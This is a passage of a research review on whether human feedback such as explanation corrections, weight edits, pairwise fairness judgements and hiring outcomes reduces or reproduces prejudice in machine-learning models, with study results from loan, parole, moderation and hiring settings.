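The original model was 74.6% accurate, and women made up 53.8% of the people it misclassified. In 16 of the 22 versions that Satriani and colleagues tried, the errors were more evenly split between women and men. They cite one version of Caipi as an example of improved fairness because women's share of the errors fell to 52.0%. But its accuracy also fell, to 66.1%. The errors were more balanced because the model had become worse for both women and men, and slightly more so for men. Misclassified women rose from 13.7% to 17.6% of all test pictures, and misclassified men rose from 11.7% to 16.3%.

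Another version of Caipi did better, raising accuracy to 75.4% and reducing women's share of the errors to 52.8%. That amounts to one or two fewer misclassified women in the test set. Most versions of the methods did achieve their immediate aim of making the model rely less on the background. However, the outlines included people's clothes, so a model could keep using stereotypes about clothing without the simulated user objecting.

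### People who edit a model's reasons

*INTERFAIR* (Majumder, He and McAuley, 2022) used feedback from real people. Its model predicted a person's profession from a short biography and gave each word two scores, one for how much it contributed to the prediction and one for how much it revealed about gender. Ten participants worked through 500 biographies and commented on the scores in ordinary sentences, such as "A person's name is unrelated to their profession." GPT-3, a language model, translated each comment into higher or lower gender scores for particular words. The system then recalculated the words' contributions and the prediction without retraining the model.

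Majumder and colleagues measured bias by how well a separate program could guess a person's gender from the words the model relied on. The program scored 0.98 on the full biographies and 0.38 on the words the model used before any feedback. When participants could not change the predicted profession, their comments reduced the score to 0.30. When they could also change predictions that seemed wrong, the score was 0.33 and the model's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 85.2%.

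Accuracy may have been higher partly because participants who recognised the right profession from a biography could steer the model towards it. The bias score measures how much the chosen words reveal about gender, so it doesn't show whether the model treated men and women equally. A model can use few words that reveal gender and still make more mistakes about women than about men.

More importantly for our question, the participants were a favourable group because they were already aware of gender bias. The researchers also discarded feedback that seemed intended to make the model worse. The system did not keep an edit once the person moved on, which made the work repetitive but prevented one user's prejudices from affecting the predictions shown to anyone else. Caipi lacks this protection because its corrections become permanent training data.

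### Adjusting the weights of a loan model

For *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2021), Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues recruited a much larger group and did not select for awareness of bias. They trained a loan model on 1,000 real decisions from a financial company. The model based its decisions on a weighted sum of 26 attributes. It approved foreigners at 0.718 times the rate of citizens, below the ratio of 0.8 that American law treats as a sign of discrimination. The ratio in the recorded decisions was 0.854, so the model had widened the gap.

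The 388 participants spent 20 minutes examining decisions about 300 applicants. They could mark a decision as fair or unfair and drag a bar to change the weight of any attribute. They were more likely to mark a decision as unfair if it was about a foreigner (24% of judgements on average, against 16% for citizens), so as a group they seem to have noticed something wrong.

Of the 230 people who changed any weights, 115 made the model fairer by this measure and 115 made it less fair. The average ratio was 0.91 in the first group and 0.63 in the second. When Nakao and colleagues averaged everyone's changes, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the legal threshold, because the improvements were larger than the declines.

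One might also expect an even split if people's changes had nothing to do with fairness. Random changes to the weights could even raise the ratio on average, since they would disrupt whatever had made the original model unfair. The study did not test random changes or report the accuracy of the adjusted models, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from good judgement.

The half of participants who helped foreigners and the half who harmed them did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ in the weight they gave to other attributes, such as the applicant's credit risk and the type of loan. Participants could therefore have had good intentions about foreigners and still made the model worse for them.

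### Showing people the effects of their feedback

Nakao and colleagues' participants could not see the effects of their changes. *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) reports one study with the same restriction and another in which participants could watch the model change. Both studies used public loan data, a more complex model built from decision trees, and three protected attributes: gender, marital status and age.

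In the first study, 58 people without a background in AI had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and change the weights of attributes. The researchers added the marked applications to the training data, reversing the outcome wherever someone had marked it unfair. They retrained the model once with everyone's feedback and once with each participant's feedback separately.

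In the second study, 66 people could mark decisions as unfair or change weights, and the model retrained after each piece of feedback. The screen showed two fairness measures for each protected attribute, the demographic parity ratio and the average odds difference. The demographic parity ratio is the approval rate of the least-approved group divided by that of the most-approved group, so 1 is best. The average odds difference combines the gaps between groups in right and wrong approvals, so 0 is best. Participants could undo their latest change if they disliked its effect.

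The table shows the results of pooling everyone's feedback.

| | Study 1: before | Labels | Labels and weights | Study 2: before | Labels | Labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Parity ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Parity ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Odds difference, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
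| Odds difference, marital status | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Odds difference, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |

The improvements in the first study were very small. If the model approved 50% of the better-treated gender, a parity ratio of 0.76 would mean approving 38% of the other, and 0.77 would mean 38.5%. The equal opportunity gap also narrowed for all three attributes. But the share of approvals that turned out to be right became less equal between genders.

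The models built from one person's feedback varied more. About a quarter of the participants made the parity ratio for gender worse, and most of them also worsened it for marital status and age. Almost everyone improved the odds difference for gender, but most worsened it for the other two attributes. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not predict their effect on either measure.

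In the second study, seeing the effects of their feedback did not stop participants from making the model less fair. When the researchers pooled the labels, both displayed measures got worse for gender and age, and worse still when they included the weight changes. Taka and colleagues consider the results for gender acceptable because the parity ratio stayed above 0.8, but it fell to 0.78 with the weight changes. The measures improved only for marital status, and only when the researchers used the labels without the weight changes.

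The results for individual models in the second study were a little better. On average, participants still worsened every gender measure and the parity ratio for age, but they improved the odds difference for age. This improvement may have disappeared with pooling because everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same few cases and their conflicting answers all went into the training data.

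The two studies are not enough to conclude that showing people the effects is harmful, because the second study also had different training data, a simpler interface, and a model that was already fairer on gender, which left less room for improvement. Many participants found the task confusing or too rushed, and 35 of the 66 said they relied on intuitive judgements of individual applications.

Some participants also had a different goal. When Taka and colleagues asked what fairness meant, 31 participants chose treating people the same whether or not the law protects them, and 25 chose avoiding disproportionate harm to protected groups. The screen showed measures of the second definition. The pooled results hardly changed on a measure of the first, which checks whether a decision changes when only the protected attribute does. A participant could therefore lower the parity ratio while doing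 what they thought was fair.

This makes it hard to filter out bad feedback. Taka and colleagues suggest that a developer might ignore people who consistently make a model less fair, but note that who those people are depends on the fairness measure. Biased labels make the problem worse. In the earlier table of copying and correct models, the correct model failed equalized odds on the recorded labels and the discriminatory one passed. A developer who filtered participants by that measure would exclude those who had corrected the model.

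### Is correcting reasons safer than supplying labels?

The argument for having people correct a model's reasons, rather than its decisions, is that a named protected attribute is easy to spot. People can decide that gender should not count without the knowledge and judgement needed to assess whether an applicant is creditworthy, both of which prejudice can influence. In the first study by Taka and colleagues, 28 participants changed the weight of gender, reducing it by 73% on average.

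This advantage is limited because a developer hardly needs people to get it. Heidrich and colleagues acknowledge that FairCaipi can run without human feedback when the labels are available, and they ran their own test that way. If the only task is to object whenever gender appears in an explanation, a program will do it more reliably than a prejudiced person.

People also don't reject every protected attribute they see. In that first study, participants who changed the weight of marital status more than doubled it on average, and those who changed the weight of age raised it by 63%. They may have thought that both attributes help predict repayment, but the explanation still let them make the model rely more on legally protected characteristics. A prejudiced person could do the same with gender or race. In the image-search study, more sexist people were less likely to object to a clearly visible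 stereotype, and there is no obvious reason they would object to one in an explanation.

Proxies are a bigger problem. If a model rejects graduates of a women's college and the explanation lists the college but not gender, FairCaipi's rule would not flag the decision. A person could object, but only if they noticed the link between the college and gender and thought it mattered. Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to fail in such cases, and the results for nationality in Nakao and colleagues' study suggest that this is a practical concern. Isley and colleagues' admissions model reproduced almost all of the bias in its labels even though gender was not an input, so an explanation that listed the model's inputs could not have shown gender.

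Explanations can also make people less critical. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an online experiment in which some participants saw extra explanatory material, such as accuracy statistics. The material was correct but did not help participants judge whether the model was fair. It increased support for a discriminatory model, which would give people less reason to correct it.

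The two studies by Taka and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison because they include results with labels alone and with weight changes added. In the first study, adding the weight changes made little difference. In the second, all six displayed measures were worse with the weight changes than with labels alone. The parity ratio for marital status, the only attribute that labels alone had improved, dropped from 0.75 to 0.69.

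On this evidence, correcting reasons is safer only when the interface restricts people to removing a named protected attribute. A prejudiced user can then do no worse to the explanations than leave a biased one uncorrected. If users can mark any feature, as in the original Caipi, a prejudiced user could mark a woman's good degree as irrelevant, and the program would add several examples teaching the model to ignore it. Even well-meaning users may disagree about which reasons are good, since people who give the same label often mark different words to justify it.

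None of these studies measured participants' prejudices, so they can't show directly how a biased person's corrections differ from anyone else's. FairCaipi and the picture study had no participants. Majumder and colleagues chose people who knew about gender bias, Taka and colleagues recorded demographic details, and Nakao and colleagues inferred participants' cultural attitudes from their countries. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), 70 people used a dashboard to look for the group that a model treated worst. The study tested their understanding of fairness measures but not their attitudes.

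The parole experiment by Daish and colleagues measured people's unaided decisions, but participants did not retrain a model, and each made too few decisions to reliably estimate that person's bias. A better test could reuse its criminal histories, each of which appeared in four versions: for a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. If participants judged enough of these matched cases before correcting a model, researchers could see whether the people who treated the versions differently also approved the model's biased reasons.

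## Learning a rule of fairness from human judgements

A developer can also ask people whether two applicants deserve the same treatment, then train the model to respect their answers. The developer hopes that a recruiter who underrates women when judging applicants one at a time will still agree, when comparing a man and a woman with the same record, that both should get the same result.

### Similar people, similar outcomes

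Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar outcomes. Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2012. Measures such as equal opportunity compare whole groups and promise nothing to any one person, whereas individual fairness applies to every pair of people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, writes the condition as

D(u, v) ≥ d(C(u), C(v)) for all people u and v

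D(u, v) is how different the two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. C(u) is the model's outcome for u, which can be a probability, and d is the difference between two outcomes. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1 and the model approves one with 70% probability, it must approve the other with a probability between 60% and 80%.

The hard part is finding D. Few people could write down a formula for how similar two applicants are, so Ilvento works it out from a person's answers to two kinds of question. A triplet question asks whether a is more like b or more like c, which she expects people to find fairly easy. A distance question asks for a number, which is much harder to give consistently. Her method uses as few of the hard questions as possible:

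1. The developer picks one person, r, as a reference point.
2. The human judge, whom Ilvento calls the arbiter, answers triplet questions until everyone else is in order of distance from r.
3. The arbiter gives numerical distances for the first and last people in the order. If the two numbers are close, everyone in between gets the same distance. If not, the program splits the list in half and repeats this step for each half.
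4. The program estimates the difference between x and y as |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|.

Apart from a small rounding error, this estimate can be too low but never too high. If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.3 apart. Two people who are both 0.4 from r might be identical or as much as 0.8 apart, and the program treats them as identical. Underestimating the distance is safe for fairness because it only makes the rule stricter, but it may force the model to treat very different people alike. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate for each pair recovers some of the lost detail.

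### What remains if the arbiter is prejudiced

Ilvento assumes an arbiter who is free from explicit biases, knows the subject and answers honestly. Without that assumption, the mathematics guarantees fairness only by the arbiter's own standard. Suppose the arbiter adds 0.3 to the distance between anyone in group A and anyone in group B. Two equally qualified people from different groups are then 0.3 apart, and the model may give one an 80% chance of approval and the other 50%. Adding reference people doesn't help, because the same 0.3 appears whichever group the reference people come from.

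But an exaggerated distance does less harm than a biased label, which trains the model to reject someone. The exaggerated distance only permits unequal treatment, so the model is no worse than it would be without the rule. The arbiter does more harm by understating a distance, for example by treating a well-qualified person in B as the equal of a poorly qualified person in A.

When arbiters disagree slightly, Ilvento suggests taking the smallest of their distances. One arbiter who recognises two people as equals could then protect them even if all the others were prejudiced, but one arbiter could also impose a false equivalence on everybody. She recommends that arbiters discuss serious disagreements. To catch prejudice that arbiters don't notice in themselves, she proposes a spot check in which the developer asks an arbiter whether race or gender should matter to a judgement. If the arbiter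 says no, the developer gives other arbiters the same question with that information removed or changed. She does not consider this a complete solution, and her paper is theoretical and includes no trial with real arbiters.

A newer method needs no distance questions and tolerates mistakes. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that arbiters make more mistakes on triplet questions when the choice is close. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, for example, an arbiter picks the nearer person 73% of the time. Olson and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the distance underlying the arbiters' answers as the number of answers grows. They take that distance to be the true one, but if the arbiters share a prejudice, collecting more answers will only reproduce it more precisely.

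### Constraints from judges who may contradict themselves

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, collect fairness judgements without using a distance between people. Their judges see two people, say Amy and Ben, and choose one of four answers: treat them the same, treat Amy at least as well as Ben, treat Ben at least as well as Amy, or no constraint. If h is the model's probability of a favourable outcome, the first answer requires h(Amy) = h(Ben), and the second requires h(Amy) ≥ h(Ben).

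The judges need not be consistent, with each other or with themselves. Someone might want Amy treated at least as well as Ben, Ben at least as well as Carl, and Carl at least as well as Amy. A model can satisfy all three demands by treating the three people identically, and a model that treats everyone identically satisfies any set of answers. Such a model would be useless, so the algorithm looks for the most accurate model that meets the constraints approximately. It has two allowances:

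- For any pair, the model may break the constraint by up to γ at no cost.
- Beyond γ, the program multiplies the excess by the share of judges who wanted the constraint. The average over all pairs shown must not exceed η.

Suppose half the judges want Amy treated at least as well as Ben, but the model favours Ben by 80% to 50%, a gap of 0.3. If γ is 0.1, the excess is 0.2, which counts as 0.1 towards the average because only half the judges wanted this constraint. A larger η lets the algorithm violate a few hard-to-satisfy constraints to gain accuracy.

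The algorithm still measures accuracy against ordinary labels, which may be biased. The worked example for Blum and Stangl's theorem shows how comparisons could counteract that bias. In that example, the annotator rejects 40% of qualified people in group B, and a model trained in the ordinary way rejects everyone in the group. The table shows the results when the model must satisfy different answers to the comparisons exactly.

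| People who must get equal treatment | Whom the model accepts | Errors on recorded labels | Errors on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | Strong records in A | 23.0% | 29% |
| Strong records in A and strong records in B | Strong records in both groups | 23.6% | 20% |
| Weak records in A and strong records in B | Strong records in A | 23.0% | 29% |
| Both of these constraints | Nobody | 44.0% | 50% |

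One sensible comparison is enough to recover the best rule. The comparison depends on people's records and not on their labels, so it would also work if the annotator rejected half of the qualified people with strong records and none of those with weak ones. Equal opportunity fails under that pattern. The prejudiced comparison in the third row has no effect by itself, but it ruins the model when combined with the sensible one. The sensible comparison helps only if people with the same record are equally qualified in both groups. Here the judge, rather than the developer, makes that assumption.

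Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of Florida defendants, including their race but not whether they had reoffended, and said which pairs the model should treat equally. Without constraints, the best model made wrong predictions for 32% of defendants. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, while others lowered it towards the level of guessing. Among students who chose about 16 constraints each, the resulting error rates differed by up to 8 percentage points, so the number of constraints only partly explains the loss of accuracy.

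Enforcing the students' answers more strictly tended to narrow the gap in false positives (defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend) between Black and white defendants. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because random constraints might have narrowed the gap too. Any constraint of this kind pushes the model towards treating everyone alike, and a model that treats everyone alike has no gap.

### Do comparisons draw out less bias than labels?

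The case for this kind of feedback depends on four premises:

1. Prejudiced people apply a double standard when they judge cases one at a time.
2. When the same people see two similar cases together, they agree that both deserve the same treatment.
3. Their prejudice doesn't distort their view of which cases are similar.
4. Training carries their answers over to people whom nobody compared.

There is good evidence for a double standard in single judgements, such as the guesses about students' exam results. The claim that direct comparison removes it has been tested much less. A proper test would have the same people judge matched cases first separately and later in pairs.

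Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) did only the first half in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*. Twenty Americans who had served on juries rated 200 defendants, one at a time, on how likely each was to reoffend. The researchers then inferred a similarity measure from the ratings, for example by treating defendants with equal ratings as similar. On defendants not used in training, the learned measures matched the order of the ratings better than a simple unweighted distance did. But such a measure can inherit any double standard in the ratings. If jurors gave a Black defendant a 4 and a white defendant with the same record a 2, the measure could classify the two as different and permit unequal treatment. Wang and colleagues did not test for racial bias. They chose single ratings partly because such data already exist, but this gives up the benefit that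 comparisons are supposed to bring.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of direct comparison in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories, one labelled low-risk and the other high-risk, and asked whether the difference in labels was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, and others also saw race, age or sex. Participants answered "fair" 54.0% of the time when they were not shown race and 55.9% when they were, a gap that was not statistically significant. In 11 of the 13 written comments that mentioned race, participants called the difference in labels unfair and gave race no weight.

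This is consistent with the idea that people set race aside when they compare two cases, but it is far from proving it. With about 800 ratings in each condition, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 7, and the range is wider still because each person gave 14 ratings. Nguyen and colleagues also report only overall rates, which would not have changed if participants had become more tolerant of high-risk labels for Black defendants and equally less tolerant of them for white defendants. Participants could earn a bonus for judgements that matched "common sense", which may have encouraged socially acceptable answers.

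The result without race is also a problem for the proposal. More than half the answers accepted opposite labels for similar defendants, often with only a small difference to justify them. In one example, both defendants had 15 arrests, but one had one conviction and the other had two. A prejudiced judge could use such a difference as an excuse for treating the defendants differently.

Seeing people side by side does not by itself prevent biased judgements. In the student data, the labels were biased against boys even when they came from ranking students against each other. But those participants were deciding who was better, not who deserved equal treatment, and the wording of the question may matter more than the number of people shown. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found in *Explaining Models* that, even for single decisions, the style of explanation and people's prior views affected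 what they considered fair.

Prejudice could also affect whom people judge to be similar. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, warn that widespread bias may mislead even well-meaning people who compare members of different groups. They instead propose ranking each group separately and linking people at the same level, so that the model must treat the top tenth of women like the top tenth of men. A judge who underrates all women equally would still rank them correctly, but one who looks down on graduates of a women's college would rank those graduates too low. The method also assumes that the two groups are equally deserving at every level.

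The most recent study, *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), avoids the problem instead of testing it. Shah hid the defendants' race and asked ten annotators which defendants were similar, comparing Black defendants only with other Black defendants and white defendants only with other white defendants. In a second study, 30 Black and 30 white respondents judged how far apart the risk scores of similar defendants could fairly be. Black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents 50%, but the data did not establish a real difference between the two sets of respondents. Shah points out that a rule built only from comparisons within groups would let a model give everyone in one group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1.

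### Who asks for equal treatment

People also disagree about which cases deserve equal treatment. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) used language models and word lists to rewrite online comments so that they mentioned a different group, for example women instead of Catholics. For more than 75% of the pairs, crowdworkers agreed that a moderator should treat the two versions alike.

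In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) showed each of 1,000 annotators 20 of the 1,500 pairs of comments that had caused the most disagreement. The annotators said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, then guessed what the average American would answer. The table gives the odds that one group of annotators accepted unequal treatment, divided by the odds for the other group. A figure below 1 means the first group asked for equal treatment more often.

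| Annotators compared | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over / younger | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents / Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans / Democrats | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| High school / bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| White / non-white | 0.94 (not significant) | 0.91 |
| LGBTQ+ / others | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.25 |
| Men / women | 1.01 (not significant) | 0.97 (not significant) |

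These differences are moderate. If 30% of annotators with a degree accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 25% of those with only a high-school education did. Lerner and colleagues' figures show older annotators asking for equal treatment more often, although they describe the opposite pattern for people's own opinions in their discussion of age. Annotators also insisted on equal treatment more often when the comments differed in gender than when they differed in race (an odds ratio of 0.68).

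These results don't show which groups the annotators favoured, because Lerner and colleagues combined everyone who accepted unequal treatment, whichever comment they would rather delete. Someone who would protect only Christians from an insult therefore counts the same as someone who would protect only Muslims. The researchers also didn't ask annotators to judge the comments separately, so the study can't show whether comparing them reduced anyone's bias.

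### From answers to a model

Dorner and colleagues trained a classifier on crowdworkers' answers to predict which new pairs of comments deserve equal treatment. They used active learning to choose which pairs the crowdworkers should label. They then trained a toxicity filter with a penalty for scoring two comments differently when the classifier predicted that they deserved equal treatment.

Lerner and colleagues tested whether it matters whose answers train the first of these models. They had too few personal opinions to train on, so their models learned annotators' guesses about the average American. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%. Performance differed significantly between models trained on different gender, race or age groups, but a model did not usually predict its own group best. For example,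 training on annotators under 38 gave 60.5% on that group's answers and 62.9% on older people's. Developers therefore can't rely on just training a model on a neglected group's answers to make it reflect that group's views.

Letting the separate models vote worked better, beating a single model trained on everyone's answers for eight of nine broad groups. For non-white annotators, it raised balanced accuracy from 56.5% to 60.5%. Some of that gain may have come from combining several models, which often improves accuracy regardless of who supplied the data. Comparing the vote with a vote among the same number of models, each trained on everyone's answers, would show whether it did.

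A model may satisfy the learned rule perfectly and still lead to the same decisions. Shah took a model that predicts reoffending and moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.8 became 0.53 and 0.3 became 0.48. The share of pairs of similar defendants whose scores were too far apart fell from 22% to zero, but with a cut-off of 0.5, every defendant received the same decision as before. A developer who uses such a rule needs to check the final decisions as well as the scores.

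## Field evidence from hiring and bail decisions

Researchers can later check the results of some professional decisions, such as whether a new employee performs well or a defendant released before trial stays out of trouble. A model trained on these results doesn't have to rely on anyone's opinion of who deserved the job or the release. But the results are known only for people who were hired or released, and whoever chose them may have been prejudiced.

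### Outcomes known only for the people chosen

An employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and police never find out what a pedestrian they didn't search was carrying. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because someone's decision determines whether a label exists.

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a machine-learning model trained on a prejudiced person's records can favor the group that person is prejudiced against. In their theoretical model, a decision-maker estimates each person's chance of a good outcome from recorded facts and unrecorded impressions. In the hiring version, a manager hires someone from group A if that chance is at least c, but someone from group B only if it is at least c + τ, where τ measures the manager's prejudice.

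Suppose that 300 applicants from each group have the same written record. In each group, 100 make an excellent impression and have a 90% chance of doing the job well, 100 make a good impression and have a 60% chance, and 100 make a poor impression and have a 30% chance. The manager requires a chance of at least 50% in A and 75% in B. The manager therefore hires 200 people from A, of whom 150 do well, and only the 100 most impressive people from B, of whom 90 do well. A developer who has the written records but not the impressions could train a model to predict any of three things:

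| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well, among people hired | 75% | 90% | B |
| Being hired, among all applicants | 67% | 33% | A |
| Being hired and doing well, among all applicants | 50% | 30% | A |
| For comparison: true chance of doing well, all applicants | 60% | 60% | Neither |

A model trained on the results of the people hired favours B, because only the best people in that group met the stricter standard. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that as τ grows, the model's prediction for B stays the same or rises. The prediction also becomes less accurate. In the example, the model overestimates both groups but overestimates B by more.

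A model trained on a prejudiced manager's hiring decisions copies the prejudice. A model trained to predict whether someone will be hired and do well also copies it, because it counts everyone the manager rejected as a failure.

Bias reversal depends on the form of the prejudice. If the manager applied the same standard to both groups but threw away half of B's applications unread, 75% of the people hired from B would do well, the same as in A, and the model would favour neither group. Rambachan and Roth also assume that nobody distorts the outcome. If supervisors failed to credit one in six of the successful employees from B, B's recorded success rate would fall from 90% to 75% and its advantage would disappear. With more distortion, the model would favour A.

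Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. Prejudiced officers search people on weaker grounds, which adds low-risk people to the data and lowers the share of searches that find anything. Rambachan and Roth trained a model on some of the searches to estimate each person's chance of carrying contraband. The model used the officer's stated reason for the stop as a stand-in for the unrecorded impression. For the remaining searches, they pretended that officers had made only half. They simulated growing prejudice by varying the cut-offs so that Black pedestrians' share of that half rose from 80% to 95%.

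As the simulated prejudice grew, a new model trained on what the searches found put fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Models that predicted whether a search would occur, or whether one would occur and find something, put more Black pedestrians in that half. The search results were real, but the researchers had added the prejudice. The results would themselves be biased if an officer had planted evidence or ignored what a white pedestrian was carrying.

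### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's experimental résumé-screening tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and résumés that included the word "women's". Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters, in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, that a team had been building the programs since 2014 and that they gave applicants one to five stars. Goodman explains in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that selects résumés like those in its training data will reproduce the existing workforce.

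Besides being prejudiced, Amazon's tool was producing almost random results when the company shut it down, according to the Reuters report carried by Arab News (2018). The case shows that a model can learn a bias from past hiring, but it doesn't show whether the tool treated women worse than Amazon's recruiters did.

### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

In Rambachan and Roth's model, the manager's impressions predict performance. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, instead considers recruiters swayed by irrelevant things such as the weather or a sports result. These influences make individual decisions worse, but they also lead prejudiced recruiters to sometimes interview people they would normally reject. The results of those interviews can give a model evidence that the recruiters were wrong.

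In Cowgill's model, a recruiter chooses one of two candidates to interview. The better candidate would pass with probability p₁ and the other with a lower probability p₀. The recruiter is prejudiced against the better candidate's group and chooses that candidate with probability q, which is at most one half. The training data show only who received an offer, so anyone whom the recruiter didn't interview counts as a failure. The recorded success rates are then qp₁ for the better type of candidate and (1 − q)p₀ for the other type. The algorithm always picks the type with the higher recorded rate, so it picks the better one if

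qp₁ > (1 − q)p₀

The table shows what happens if the better candidates pass 60% of interviews and the others 30%.

| How often the recruiter picks the better candidate | Recorded success, better type | Recorded success, other type | Pass rate of recruiter's choices | Pass rate of algorithm's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% of the time | 12% | 24% | 36% | 30% |
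| 40% of the time | 24% | 18% | 42% | 60% |

If the recruiter is perfectly consistent, the algorithm copies the prejudice exactly. If the recruiter is slightly inconsistent, the algorithm leaves the better candidates worse off, because it never makes the chance exceptions that had helped them. Once the recruiter picks the better candidate more than a third of the time, the algorithm corrects the prejudice.

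However, this correction happens only if the disadvantaged candidates are better. If both types passed equally often, the algorithm would always choose whichever type the recruiter preferred, even if the preference was slight. Glickman and Sharot's network exaggerated a small bias in much the same way.

The problem comes from counting rejected people as failures. A developer who knew whom the recruiter had interviewed could train only on those people. Among them, the better type would pass 60% of the time and the other type 30%, however rarely the recruiter chose the better type. But a recruiter who almost never chose the better type would provide few examples of it.

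Cowgill also considers interviewers who grade one group unfairly. If they failed more than half of the better candidates who deserved to pass, the pass rate for all the better candidates would drop below 30%. No amount of inconsistency in choosing whom to interview could then correct the algorithm. In an earlier version of the theory, *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), Cowgill warns that experts' decisions may be poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

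### A field experiment with software engineers

Cowgill tested an algorithm at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The algorithm had learned from several hundred thousand past applications, labelled by whether the applicant received an offer. Over about a year, it scored roughly 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company randomly chose half of these 800 for an automatic interview and let its recruiters decide whether to interview the others. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

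The recruiters interviewed about half of the algorithm's candidates on their own. Automatic invitations raised that share by 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining candidates had withdrawn. Comparing the group that received automatic invitations with the group that didn't therefore isolates the people whom the algorithm chose but the recruiters would have rejected. These people passed 37% of their interviews, so the invitations produced about 30 more interviews and 11 more offers per 100 candidates.

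The extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those who joined the company were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill reports that the gains came from unconventional candidates, including women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious colleges.

Most of these results rely on interviews, which may be biased. The algorithm had learned to predict whom the company would approve, so its candidates passed at a high rate partly because it had learned the interviewers' tastes. Its candidates did not differ from the recruiters' in ratings of general aptitude but were rated higher on leadership and "cultural fit", which an interviewer's prejudices can influence more easily. The productivity results are a more independent check because they count lines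 of code added and deleted, but this measure is crude and covers only people who were hired.

The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm was better than the recruiters at finding people who would pass. There is much less evidence that the recruiters' inconsistency was the reason. The March 2020 draft gives this reason in its introduction, but the sections meant to report the role of noise and the differences between types of candidate are blank. Cowgill's CV of May 2026 doesn't list the paper among his selected publications.

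The company also showed recruiters some of the algorithm's choices and asked whether they agreed. They approved 85% of the candidates who had not withdrawn, compared with 60% when they judged without knowing the algorithm's choice. Routinely showing recruiters the algorithm's choices could therefore reduce the independent variation in their decisions that later versions of the algorithm would need.

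### Interviewing people to learn about them

A company can also create this variation deliberately. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) simulated this using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The study began as a 2020 working paper, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published the final version in 2026.

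The company rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés and hired about 10% of those it interviewed. Li, Raymond and Bergman trained two models on the 2016 and 2017 applicants whom the company had interviewed. The models then chose from nearly 40,000 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019, and the researchers updated both models as new results arrived.

One model exploits what it already knows by choosing the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other also explores, using the score

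predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 10% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 8% with an uncertainty of 5. The exploiting model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model scores them at about 14 and 18, so it ranks the second higher. Like active learning, it selects uncertain cases, but it learns from interview results instead of an annotator's labels.

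| | Recruiters | Exploiting model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic people among those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women among those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share hired after an interview | 10% | 32% (estimated) | 27% (estimated) |

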